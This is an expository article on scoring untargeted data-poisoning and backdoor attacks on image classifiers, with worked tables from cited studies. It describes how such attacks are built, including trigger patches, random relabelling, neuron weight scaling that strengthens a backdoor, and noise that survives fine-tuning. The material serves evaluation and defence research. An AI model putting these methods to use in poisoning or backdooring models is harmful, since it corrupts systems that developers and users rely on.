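# How untargeted data-poisoning and backdoor attacks are scored

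## Untargeted poisoning and what there is to measure

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker alters some of the examples before training, and the trained model then makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance, so evaluators can count how often the model gives it. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, so evaluators have to decide what to count.

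Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might classify a photograph of a road sign as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. Its developer fits it to a training set of examples labelled with the correct class, then checks it on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it classifies correctly. The training examples that the attacker alters form the poison set, and their share of the training data is the poison rate.

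The attacker can change the images, the labels or both. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), explains that a label-flip attack changes only the labels, while a clean-label attack leaves the labels correct and alters the images too slightly to change their meaning. The survey also explains that collecting and labelling data is expensive, so developers take it from outside sources that an attacker may have tampered with. Others outsource the whole training job to a firm, which can then alter any part of it.

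### With or without a trigger, with or without a target

A trigger is a pattern, such as a small image patch, that the attacker adds to an input. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input carries the trigger. Attacks differ in whether they use a trigger and, independently, in whether the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. Road signs can illustrate all four combinations.

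| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | The model classifies one particular photograph, of the stop sign at a certain junction, as a speed-limit sign. | The model misclassifies ordinary photographs of signs, as many as possible and in any way. |
| Trigger | The model classifies any stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. | The model assigns any sign with a yellow square on it to some wrong class. |

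In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built both attacks in the bottom row. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto training photographs of signs. For the targeted version, they relabelled the stop signs that carried the square as speed-limit signs. For the untargeted version, they gave each altered sign a random wrong label. The attacker also needs access to the input at test time, because someone has to stick the square on the sign. The attacks in the top row require nothing more from the attacker after training.

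The attack in the top right cell, tampering with training data to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, has several names in the literature. The plainest is "trigger-free poisoning". Cinà and colleagues call it both "indiscriminate" and "availability" poisoning. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) separates those two terms by method, and reserves "indiscriminate" for attacks that may add new examples to the training set or change existing ones without restriction. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) defines the attack by its outcome, an overall loss of the model's usefulness. Scoring depends on the outcome, which is the same under either name.

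A more troublesome habit is to combine the two questions in one list. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks into untargeted, targeted and backdoor. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly divides poisoning attacks into availability, targeted and backdoor. Neither list has an obvious place for an untargeted backdoor. The omission is understandable, since backdoor attacks are usually targeted, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), and Cinà and colleagues include the attacker's chosen class in their definition of a backdoor. But Gu and colleagues allowed for both targeted and untargeted backdoors in 2017, and newer work such as *CUBA* (2025) and *BadBone* (2026) sets out to build untargeted ones.

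The word "targeted" is ambiguous. Cinà and colleagues distinguish which inputs an attack affects (a specific set, or any) from which error it causes (a specific class, or any class but the true one). Someone who wants the photograph from the junction misread as any wrong class has a target in the first sense but not the second. The second sense is the one that matters for scoring triggered inputs, because it determines which outputs count as a success.

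Two attacks can use the same training recipe and still be scored differently. *BadBone* describes two ways to label the triggered images for an untargeted backdoor: with a random wrong class, or with the next class in the list, so that class 3 becomes class 4. Gu and colleagues used the same shift on handwritten digits, but they scored the outputs against the shifted labels. If the model reads a triggered 3 as an 8, the attack fails by their measure because the output is not 4, but succeeds by an untargeted measure because the output is not 3. "Untargeted" therefore describes which outputs the attacker will accept, and this cannot be determined from the altered data alone.

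### Why an attacker may have no target

NIST describes availability attacks as attacks that degrade the whole model to prevent its use, and its examples go back to early spam filters. Researchers wrote training emails, marked as spam, that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails starts to block legitimate messages. The attacker doesn't care which messages are blocked, as long as enough are. A backdoor can also cause untargeted errors, at moments the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign may not care whether the car misreads it as a speed limit sign or a warning sign.

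Other attackers want to pick a target but can't. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) imagine an attacker who offers an unofficial download of a public dataset, such as CEM500K, a set of 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells. The attacker can paste a trigger onto any image. But the images have no labels, and the attacker didn't build the dataset and lacks the expertise to tell what the images show.

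An attacker without labels cannot use the usual method for a targeted backdoor, which puts the trigger on images of one class only. For example, in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted their trigger onto photographs of Rottweilers so that the model would associate the patch with that breed. They had to know which photographs showed Rottweilers. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker without labels can instead aim for an untargeted backdoor, which makes the model do badly on triggered inputs while it still works on ordinary ones.

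Untargeted backdoors can produce quite different patterns of error. Saha and colleagues also tried an untargeted version, in which they put the trigger on training images picked at random from all categories. They expected accuracy to fall without any one category dominating the predictions. Wang and colleagues choose images that resemble one another, hoping that most belong to a single class, whichever it is. Their attacker wants the errors concentrated in one class, and the researcher afterwards names the class that receives most triggered inputs the "pseudo-target class". In *CUBA*, one of the attacker's goals is to spread errors over as many classes as possible.

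### Where the labels enter

An attacker has reason to poison the dataset in Wang and colleagues' scenario because developers do train on images without human labels, which is called self-supervised learning. The model, an encoder, learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, its representation. In the family of methods that Wang and colleagues and Saha and colleagues mainly study, each training step makes two randomly altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, and adjusts the encoder to bring their representations closer together. Some of these methods also push the representations of different images apart.

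An encoder of this kind may place photographs of stop signs near one another, but it does not output class labels such as "stop sign". To get a classifier, and to measure how good the representations are, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a linear probe on its outputs. The probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples which regions of the representation space go with which class.

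Wang and colleagues started from labelled collections and split each training set nine to one. They discarded the labels from the larger part, and the attacker then added the trigger to chosen images in it before the encoder was trained on the whole part. They trained the probe on the smaller part, which kept its labels, and computed the scores on a separate labelled test set. Saha and colleagues used a similar procedure, training the probe on 1% or 10% of the labelled images and making sure that none of these were poisoned.

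The attacker touches only unlabelled images. The victim has labels, perhaps only a few, for training the probe. The evaluator has labels for the test set and can report that the probe classified triggered images as Rottweilers or laptops, for example, which the attacker could not have known beforehand. The classes come from the victim's task, so if another victim fitted a probe for different classes to the same encoder, the same backdoor would have to be scored in those classes instead.

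In a laboratory, one research team plays all of these roles, so the simulated attacker may use information that a real one would lack. One of Wang and colleagues' methods groups the images by similarity, and they report that it often works best when the number of groups equals the true number of classes. A real attacker might not know that number. It is far less information than a label for every image, but the attacker in the experiment is still not supposed to have it.

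### The table behind the scores

Let $f$ be the trained model, which assigns an input $x$ to one of $K$ classes, and let $y$ be the true class of $x$. With a self-supervised encoder, $f$ means the encoder and the probe together. The function $T$ adds the trigger, so $T(x)$ is the same photograph with the yellow square on it. The true class of $T(x)$ is still $y$, because putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't change what kind of sign it is.

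An untargeted backdoor succeeds on a test input when

$$f(T(x)) \neq y,$$

and a targeted one with target class $t$ succeeds when $f(T(x)) = t$. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) set out both conditions in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Score each triggered test input 1 if it meets the condition and 0 if it does not, and the average is the attack's success rate. They also allow for an "identity trigger", which leaves the input as it is, so that $T(x) = x$. Trigger-free poisoning then becomes a special case, and the untargeted condition reduces to $f(x) \neq y$, an ordinary mistake on an ordinary input.

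The condition above compares the model's output with the correct label $y$, but the output could instead be compared with that of an honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues describe an untargeted attack as successful when the model misclassifies triggered inputs, but their formula requires the output to differ from the honest model's. These two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when the honest model is wrong. Suppose the honest model mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for a warning sign, and the backdoored model classifies it correctly. The attack then succeeds under the formula but fails under the written description. The condition above follows the written description. It requires only the test labels and one model, but it also credits the attacker with mistakes that the honest model would have made anyway.

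Each triggered test input has a true class and a class that the model assigned to it. Counting how many inputs have each pair of classes gives a table with $K$ rows and $K$ columns, called the confusion matrix on triggered inputs. Here is an invented example for the three kinds of road sign, with 100 test photographs of each kind, all carrying the yellow square.

| True class | Predicted: stop | Predicted: speed limit | Predicted: warning | Total |
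|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Speed limit | 5 | 85 | 10 | 100 |
| Warning | 15 | 60 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 30 | 215 | 55 | 300 |

Each row shows how the model classified the signs of one true class. Of the 100 stop signs, it labelled 10 correctly, 70 as speed-limit signs and 20 as warning signs. The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the 120 correct answers, and the other six cells hold the 180 errors. The column totals show how often the model gave each answer, right or wrong.

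The classification scores for triggered inputs summarise this table. Some add up the diagonal, or everything off it. Others take the fullest column, or describe how evenly the predictions spread over the columns. A summary is useful because the full table soon becomes unwieldy as the number of classes grows. ImageNet-100, the hundred-class photograph collection that Saha and colleagues use, has 50 validation images per class, or 5,000 images for 10,000 cells, so at least half of the cells must be empty. But every summary loses information, and papers differ in what they keep. For their random-label attack, Gu and colleagues report the diagonal class by class. Wang and colleagues report the share of triggered inputs on the diagonal and the share that falls into the pseudo-target class.

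In the same table for unaltered test inputs, the diagonal's share of the total is the clean accuracy. Trigger-free poisoning aims to reduce clean accuracy, so a low value means the attack has worked. A backdoor attacker needs clean accuracy to stay high, because a user who checks the model on held-out data will reject it if it does badly there.

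## Clean accuracy as the measure of damage when there is no trigger

A clean accuracy of 80% may mean that poisoning has spoiled a good model, or only that the task is hard. To find out which, researchers train the same kind of model twice, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and test both versions on the same unaltered inputs. Let $A_0$ be the clean accuracy after training on clean data, and $A_p$ the clean accuracy after training on poisoned data. The accuracy drop, in percentage points, is

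$$D = A_0 - A_p.$$

The relative drop, $D/A_0$, is the share of its original accuracy that the model has lost.

Both measures rank two attacks on the same model in the same order, because $A_0$ is the same for each. The order can change when the starting accuracies differ. This happens in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, where Lu, Kamath and Yu attacked two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships. One was ResNet-18, a widely used deep network, and the other was a simpler convolutional network.

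| Attack on | $A_0$ | $A_p$ | Accuracy drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 89.41% | 5.54 points | 5.8% |
| Simpler network | 69.44% | 65.15% | 4.29 points | 6.2% |

The attack on ResNet-18 did more damage as measured by the accuracy drop, but the attack on the simpler network did more as measured by the relative drop. ResNet-18 misclassified more than twice as many test images as before (10.59% instead of 5.05%), while the simpler network misclassified about a seventh more. Readers can calculate all three measures if a paper reports both $A_0$ and $A_p$.

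Authors do not always say whether an accuracy drop is absolute or relative. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes a fall from 95.12% to 28.12% as an accuracy drop of over 70%. The fall is 67 percentage points, so the 70% must be the relative drop.

In federated learning, many parties train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the parties, called clients. They train it further on their own data and send back the changes, which the server combines. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measures the accuracy drop in this setting as "attack impact", the highest accuracy the shared model reaches in any round without the attack minus the highest it reaches in any round under attack. The paper reports that on CIFAR-10, poisoning the data of 0.1% of the clients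 lowered the highest accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, an attack impact of 1.5 points.

### Label flipping as a plain case

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, applied the basic protocol to three simple classifiers. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) classify images using weighted sums of the pixel values, while a random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, retrained the classifiers and tested them on unaltered images.

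| Images | Classifier | $A_0$ | Drop at 5% | Drop at 10% | Drop at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

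The wrong labels barely changed the random forest's accuracy, while both linear classifiers lost several points. The drops do not always grow with the poison rate, but each figure comes from a single random seed, and a drop of 0.2 points on 2,000 test images amounts to four images. The gap between the random forest and the linear classifiers is much larger than that.

Wrong labels can also do little damage to a neural network's accuracy. When Lu and colleagues added mislabelled images equal to 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points. When they added as many mislabelled digits to MNIST as there were clean ones, two networks lost 0.1 points or less. The damage from flipping labels therefore depends heavily on the classifier, and a drop measured on logistic regression is a poor guide to the drop in a deep network.

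### Why the drop needs the poison rate

To do better than flipping labels, Lu and colleagues designed the poison images themselves. Their attacker knows the victim's model and training procedure, and solves

$$\max_{P}\; L_V\big(w(P)\big), \qquad w(P) = \arg\min_{w} L_{C \cup P}(w).$$

Here $C$ is the clean training data, $P$ is the poison set, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as a model's predictions get worse. Training on $C$ and $P$ together gives the model $w(P)$. The attacker looks for the poison set that gives this model the highest loss on $V$, a set of clean validation images. The problem is hard because a poison image affects that loss only through the whole training run. Lu and colleagues trained a second network to produce poison images in bulk, and adjusted it using an estimate of how the victim model's parameters would change. The poison images kept their correct labels.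 They then retrained the victim from scratch on the clean and poison images together.

With a poison set equal to 3% of the training set, this gave the 5.54-point drop on ResNet-18, after 162 hours of computation spread over eight GPUs. On MNIST, the drops ranged from 1.11 to 2.79 points. The paper reports that the hoped-for drop, one "far larger" than the poison rate, did not occur.

Unlearnable examples can bring clean accuracy close to the level of guessing. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) consider someone who wants to post photographs online without letting companies train models on them. The owner adds noise too faint for people to see, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. An algorithm designs the noise to minimize training loss, so a network trained on the photographs learns to connect the noise with the labels and learns little about what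 the photographs show. It then fails on ordinary test photographs, which lack the noise. When Huang and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image, the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 94.95% to 19.93%, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

When Lu and colleagues applied noise made by the same method at their own 3% rate, ResNet-18 lost only 0.19 points of accuracy, compared with the 75 points lost when the noise covers all the data. The larger loss therefore does not show that the noise is a stronger attack than their poison. Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy at rates in between, with a model trained on the unaltered images alone as a control.

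| Share of images altered | Trained on all images | Trained on the unaltered images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | (none left) |

At 80%, accuracy drops by 8.1 points, whereas discarding the altered images would have lowered it by 10.65. The noise has therefore reduced accuracy here only by depriving the model of training data, and even the noisy images seem to have helped a little. Huang and colleagues regard the two columns as similar, and conclude that the altered images remain unlearnable and the model learns from the clean ones. This control matters whenever an attacker alters existing images. Lu and colleagues' attacker adds images to a complete clean set, so missing data can't explain any of the drop they report.

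Newer noise seems to do more harm when poisoned images are mixed with clean ones. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, replacing half of the CIFAR-10 training images with poisoned versions lowered accuracy by 25 points, to 69.68%. Huang and colleagues' network reached 89.77% when trained on only 40% of the images, all clean. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups may differ, but losing half the clean images is unlikely to explain an accuracy as low as 69.68%.

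Papers define the poison rate differently. Lu and colleagues divide the number of added images by the size of the original training set, so their "100%" means that half of the final set is poison. Huang and colleagues divide by the size of the whole set. In federated learning, the rate is often the share of clients the attacker controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that earlier attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a phone keyboard with a billion installations. Lu and colleagues also found that, with the rate held at 3%, two older attacks on digits did less damage as the training set grew. Some earlier work had used as few as 100 training images.

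### When the victim trains differently

How far accuracy drops depends on both the attack and the training method. Huang and colleagues found that data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training, raised the accuracy of models trained on their noisy data to at most 58.51%. Adversarial training raised it to about 79%. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly makes small changes to the training images that increase the model's error, and trains the model to classify the changed images correctly.

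*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains why this works. Huang and colleagues' noise leaves the model with almost no error to learn from, but the changes made in adversarial training raise the error again. The paper proposes noise designed to keep the error low even after those changes. However, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) report in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* that different settings for adversarial training allow a network to learn from the robust version as well.

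Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also propose a countermeasure that takes less computation, for noise that is the same for every image in a class. The victim fits a linear classifier to the noisy images, which mostly picks up the simple noise patterns, then removes from each image the directions that this classifier uses. Ordinary training on the cleaned images often works better than adversarial training. They add that no method had yet fully restored accuracy to its level on clean data.

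The most recent challenge comes from fine-tuning. Instead of starting from random parameters, developers often take a network already trained on a large photograph collection and continue training it on their own data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned such a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It scored 84.10% with clean data and 61.82% with Huang and colleagues' noise, a drop of 22 points instead of 75. The robust noise lowered accuracy by under 10 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Huang and colleagues' noise lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, though on photographs of house numbers the drop was still 53 points.

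The clean fine-tuned network scored lower than a network trained from scratch, which reached 94.95%. Both models in the subtraction must therefore be trained the same way. Subtracting 61.82% from 94.95% would wrongly attribute to the noise 11 points of lost accuracy caused by the fine-tuning set-up.

Li and colleagues also built a new attack, BAIT, to get round this problem. The fine-tuned network already recognises a bird, so noise that merely accompanies the label "bird" has little effect. BAIT adds another class's noise to images of one class and adjusts it until the network gives them the other class's label, so that the noise outweighs the content of the picture. With BAIT, accuracy fell to 14.40%. However, the same team found the weakness and tested the remedy, and a later training method may well defeat BAIT too. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues observe that owners cannot change photographs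 after publishing them, so the noise has to withstand training methods developed later.

One fix is to report the accuracy drop for a range of training methods. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes APBench, a benchmark that tests eleven attacks against eight defences and four kinds of augmentation under common settings. For attacks at low poison rates, the usual defence is to filter out suspicious examples. In Lu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the best filter left most of the damage to logistic regression, reducing the drop from 2.79 to 2.13 points.

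Low accuracy also doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing from the altered images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on eleven kinds of unlearnable data, froze everything but the last layer, and fitted a new last layer with 5,000 clean images. With one kind of noise, accuracy reached 69.99%, against 35.97% for a network with random parameters. Six of the eleven networks beat the random one by at least 10 points, but a network trained on one version of Huang and colleagues' noise did not beat it. Refitting the last layer is a poor way to recover accuracy, since Huang and colleagues reached 84.30% by training on only 10,000 clean images. But the results show that some of the networks had learned useful features from images that were supposed to be unlearnable, which matters to an owner who wanted privacy.

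### The final checkpoint and the best one

Researchers save a network at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. If $A_0(t)$ and $A_p(t)$ are the clean accuracies at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the last checkpoint, there are two natural accuracy drops:

$$D_{\text{final}} = A_0(T) - A_p(T), \qquad D_{\text{best}} = \max_t A_0(t) - \max_t A_p(t).$$

A network trained on clean data usually finishes with accuracy close to the highest it reached during training. Some poisoned networks, however, learn real features early and lose them later. When Huang and colleagues gave every image in a class the same random noise, they found that a victim could avoid most of the damage by stopping after about 15 passes through the data. The noise they propose kept accuracy below 23% throughout training, which they present as one of its advantages.

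*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) compares final and highest accuracy across several attacks. Final accuracy is measured after 100 passes at one learning rate (the size of each training step), while highest accuracy is the best result at any point under four learning rates. For some attacks, including one that uses autoregressive noise, the highest accuracy exceeded 60%. Sandoval-Segura and several of his co-authors, who had designed the autoregressive noise, also found in 2023 that accuracy peaks early and then falls to the level of guessing. Measured from a clean accuracy of about 95%, the drop is around 85 points at the end of training but less than 35 at the best checkpoint. Part of that difference may come from the lower learning rates.

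Whether the final or the best checkpoint gives the fairer figure depends on the victim. A victim who suspects nothing and trains to the end gets the final checkpoint. Picking the best one requires some clean images, because held-out images from the same altered collection also contain the noise, and accuracy on them would probably stay high. The attack impact used in federated learning is based on the best round, so it would give the smaller figure. The shape of the curve also doesn't explain why the accuracy fell, as *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) argues. Reporting both drops shows how much stopping early would help.

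### A ruined class inside a good average

Clean accuracy averages over all test inputs, so severe damage to one class can look like mild damage to the whole model. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues added the same noise to every bird photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set, a tenth of the data, and left the other classes clean. The network then misclassified almost every bird in the test set but classified the other nine classes about as well as before. Birds are also a tenth of the test images, so overall accuracy can't have fallen by much more than 10 points. That is about the same drop as they got by scattering noise over 80% of the whole training set, which made the model somewhat worse at every class.

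With more classes, the damage barely changes the average. In a face recognition test, Huang and colleagues added noise to the photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. The model recognised those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. This was the aim of the method, since the 50 people did not want to be recognised. If each person had the same number of test photographs, overall accuracy would be only a third of a percentage point below 86%, and an evaluator looking only at clean accuracy would not notice the damage.

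The fix is to report accuracy for each class, calculated by dividing the correct answers in each row of the confusion matrix by the row total. Some researchers report macro-F1 instead. For each class, F1 combines the share of that class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes. Macro-F1 falls somewhat more than overall accuracy when an attack ruins one class. Suppose a model gets 95% right in each of ten equal classes, and an attack then makes it misclassify every example of one class, with the errors spread evenly over the others. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5%, while macro-F1 falls from 95% to about 81%.

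In Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping tests, accuracy and macro-F1 fell together, never more than about 0.2 points apart. They conclude that the wrong labels did broad damage rather than ruining a few classes. That is plausible, since they chose the labels at random, but macro-F1 is an average across classes, so accuracy by class would have been stronger evidence.

### Certified bounds

Every accuracy drop described so far comes from a particular attack, and a better attack might do more damage. Certified defences come with a proven limit on the damage from any attack within a stated budget. Deep Partition Aggregation, which *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites as a provable defence, shows how such a proof can work. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by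 vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part, so adding a poisoned example affects only one part.

Suppose 100 models classify a photograph, and 70 vote "stop sign", 20 vote "speed limit" and 10 vote "warning". An attacker who adds 24 examples can control at most 24 models. In the worst case, all 24 switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit", and "stop sign" still wins by 46 votes to 44. With 25 examples the attacker could force a tie. The prediction is therefore certified against any 24 added examples. The certified accuracy at that budget is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly by a margin too large for the attacker to overturn. No attack of that size can push clean accuracy below the certified accuracy, so the accuracy drop is at most the ensemble's clean accuracy before the attack minus its certified accuracy.

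The guarantee covers only the voting ensemble, not an ordinary model trained on the same data. The ensemble may also be less accurate even without an attack, because each of its models is trained on so little of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe similar guarantees in federated learning, which hold while the number of compromised clients stays below a threshold. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, two certified methods had accuracies of 74.2% and 64.1%, against 86.6% for plain averaging. Using the better one to guard against attacks in general therefore lowers accuracy by 12.4 points, while the data-poisoning attack they ran on plain averaging lowered it by 1.5. A certificate of this kind also wouldn't help against unlearnable examples, because an attacker who alters all the data affects every model in the vote.

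## Accuracy with and without the trigger in a backdoor attack

A backdoor that works as intended does not show in clean accuracy, so researchers test a backdoored model twice. The first test, on ordinary inputs, gives the clean accuracy $A_p$. Then they add the trigger to the same inputs, run the same model again, and compare the new answers with the true classes. The share it still gets right is the triggered accuracy. For $n$ test inputs,

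$$A_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i)) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. An untargeted attacker wants $A_p$ to stay high and $A_{\text{trig}}$ to be low.

The difference $A_p - A_{\text{trig}}$ is the accuracy drop under the trigger. It compares one model's accuracy on the same inputs with and without the trigger, whereas the accuracy drop in trigger-free poisoning compares two models on the same inputs. If the evaluator used different photographs for the second test, accuracy might fall because they were harder, not because of the trigger.

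### Random wrong labels on road signs

Gu and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2017, using the yellow square and random wrong labels described earlier. Their network finds the signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies each as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. They also trained a second network on unaltered data, and tested both on photographs with and without the square.

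| Accuracy of | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs | Warning signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network, no square | 87.8% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Honest network, square | 81.3% | 72.6% | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Backdoored network, no square | 87.8% | 83.2% | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| Backdoored network, square | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

(The 87.8% for the honest network on ordinary stop signs may be a slip. Another table in the paper gives 89.7%, which fits the 90.0% average better.)

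The backdoored network's accuracy fell by 85.1 points when the signs carried the square. The backdoor does not account for the whole drop, since the square also lowered the honest network's accuracy by 8 points. The backdoored network was right on only 1.3% of the signs with the square, far below the third or so it would get by guessing at random among the three classes. Gu and colleagues report that it put more than 98% of these signs into one of the two wrong classes. It must still have recognised most of the signs and used that to avoid the correct class. It learned to do this because the random label on a training sign with the square was never the correct one.

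The backdoor also lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, which Gu and colleagues describe as only marginal. The network misclassified 13.6% of ordinary signs instead of 10.0%, or about a third more. The targeted attack with the same yellow square lowered clean accuracy less, to 89.3%.

Whether 3.6 points matter depends on the minimum accuracy the user requires. Gu and colleagues assume that the user sets this minimum based on experience, a simpler model trained in-house, or a contract with the trainer. A user who required 85% would accept both backdoored networks, while one who required 88% would accept the targeted network but reject the one with random labels.

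### A backdoor that survives retraining

The same paper describes a less complete attack, in which there is a trade-off between the two scores. A user downloads the backdoored network and adapts it to five classes of Swedish road signs, keeping the layers that extract visual features and retraining the final layers on unaltered photographs of Swedish signs. The adapted network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly and 61.6% of signs with the square.

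Gu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the backdoor before the user downloads the network. They had found three groups of neurons that respond only when the square is present, and multiplied these neurons' input weights by a factor $k$.

| $k$ | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Accuracy drop under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
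| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

By triggered accuracy alone, the attack keeps improving up to $k = 100$. But between $k = 50$ and $k = 100$, triggered accuracy falls by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 3.0, so almost all the extra damage also affects ordinary signs. A Swedish network adapted from the honest one reached 72.7% on ordinary signs. The attacked network is 1.4 points below that at $k = 10$ and 13.3 points below it at $k = 100$, so an attacker worried about the user's checks would probably prefer $k = 10$.

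### Three untargeted success rates

Many papers report an untargeted success rate instead of triggered accuracy. Evaluators can calculate this rate in at least three ways, which can give different results for the same model. Suppose an evaluator tests a backdoored model on 1,000 images, first without the trigger and then with it.

| | Right with the trigger | New wrong answer with the trigger | Same wrong answer as before | Total |
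|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the trigger | 580 | 290 | (impossible) | 870 |
| Wrong without the trigger | 20 | 50 | 60 | 130 |
| Total | 600 | 340 | 60 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy is 87.0% and triggered accuracy is 60.0%, so accuracy drops by 27.0 points under the trigger. This is a net figure, since the trigger turned 290 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right.

| Rate | What counts as a success | Out of | Result |
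|---|---|---|---|
| All-input rate | A wrong answer with the trigger | All 1,000 images | 400/1,000 = 40.0% |
| Correct-first rate | A wrong answer with the trigger | The 870 images the model first got right | 290/870 = 33.3% |
| Changed-answer rate | A different answer with the trigger than without it | All 1,000 images | 360/1,000 = 36.0% |

The all-input rate, the version that Fendley and colleagues define in their review, is one minus triggered accuracy. It is simple, but it includes errors that the trigger didn't cause. Suppose the trigger had no effect, so the model gave the same 1,000 answers with and without it. The other two rates would be 0%, but the all-input rate would be 13%, because the model misclassifies 130 images even without the trigger.

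The changed-answer rate needs no labels, so someone with a suspect model and unlabelled photographs could calculate it. It also counts the 20 images that the trigger corrected, which an attacker would not consider successes. If the model gave a wrong answer for every image with the trigger, the other two rates would be 100%, but the changed-answer rate could be as low as 87%, because the 130 images it already got wrong might keep the same wrong answers.

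None of the three rates can tell a backdoor from the harm that a sticker does by covering part of a sign.

To calculate the correct-first rate or the changed-answer rate, an evaluator has to keep the answers with and without the trigger for every image. A reader who has only the two accuracies can still calculate a range for each rate. For 1,000 images, accuracies of 87.0% without the trigger and 60.0% with it mean that between 270 and 400 right answers turned wrong, depending on how many wrong answers turned right. The correct-first rate is then between 31.0% and 46.0%.

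These limits are close together when an attack succeeds almost every time. On the American road signs with random labels, the all-input rate is 98.7% and the correct-first rate must lie between 98.5% and 100%, so it hardly matters which rate is used. On the Swedish signs with $k = 1$, the all-input rate is 38.4%, but the correct-first rate could be anywhere from 17.8% to 51.3%. The range is wide because the adapted network already misclassified 25.1% of ordinary signs, and its two accuracies aren't enough to determine how many of those signs it still misclassified when the square was added.

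### Excluding the errors that were already there

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports both the all-input attack success rate (ASR-A) and the correct-first attack success rate (ASR-C). The paper uses a backdoor to protect public datasets. A dataset's owner adds it so that they can recognize any model trained on the data without permission by how it responds to the trigger. The backdoor is untargeted because a targeted one would let anyone who knew the trigger steer such a model to a chosen class.

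The experiments used two ways of poisoning the data. One gives the altered images random labels, and the other keeps the correct labels and adds faint changes to the images. Both were tested on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

| Images | Labels of altered images | Clean accuracy | ASR-A | ASR-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 90.59% | 92.30% | 92.51% |
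| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 86.99% | 89.80% | 87.56% |
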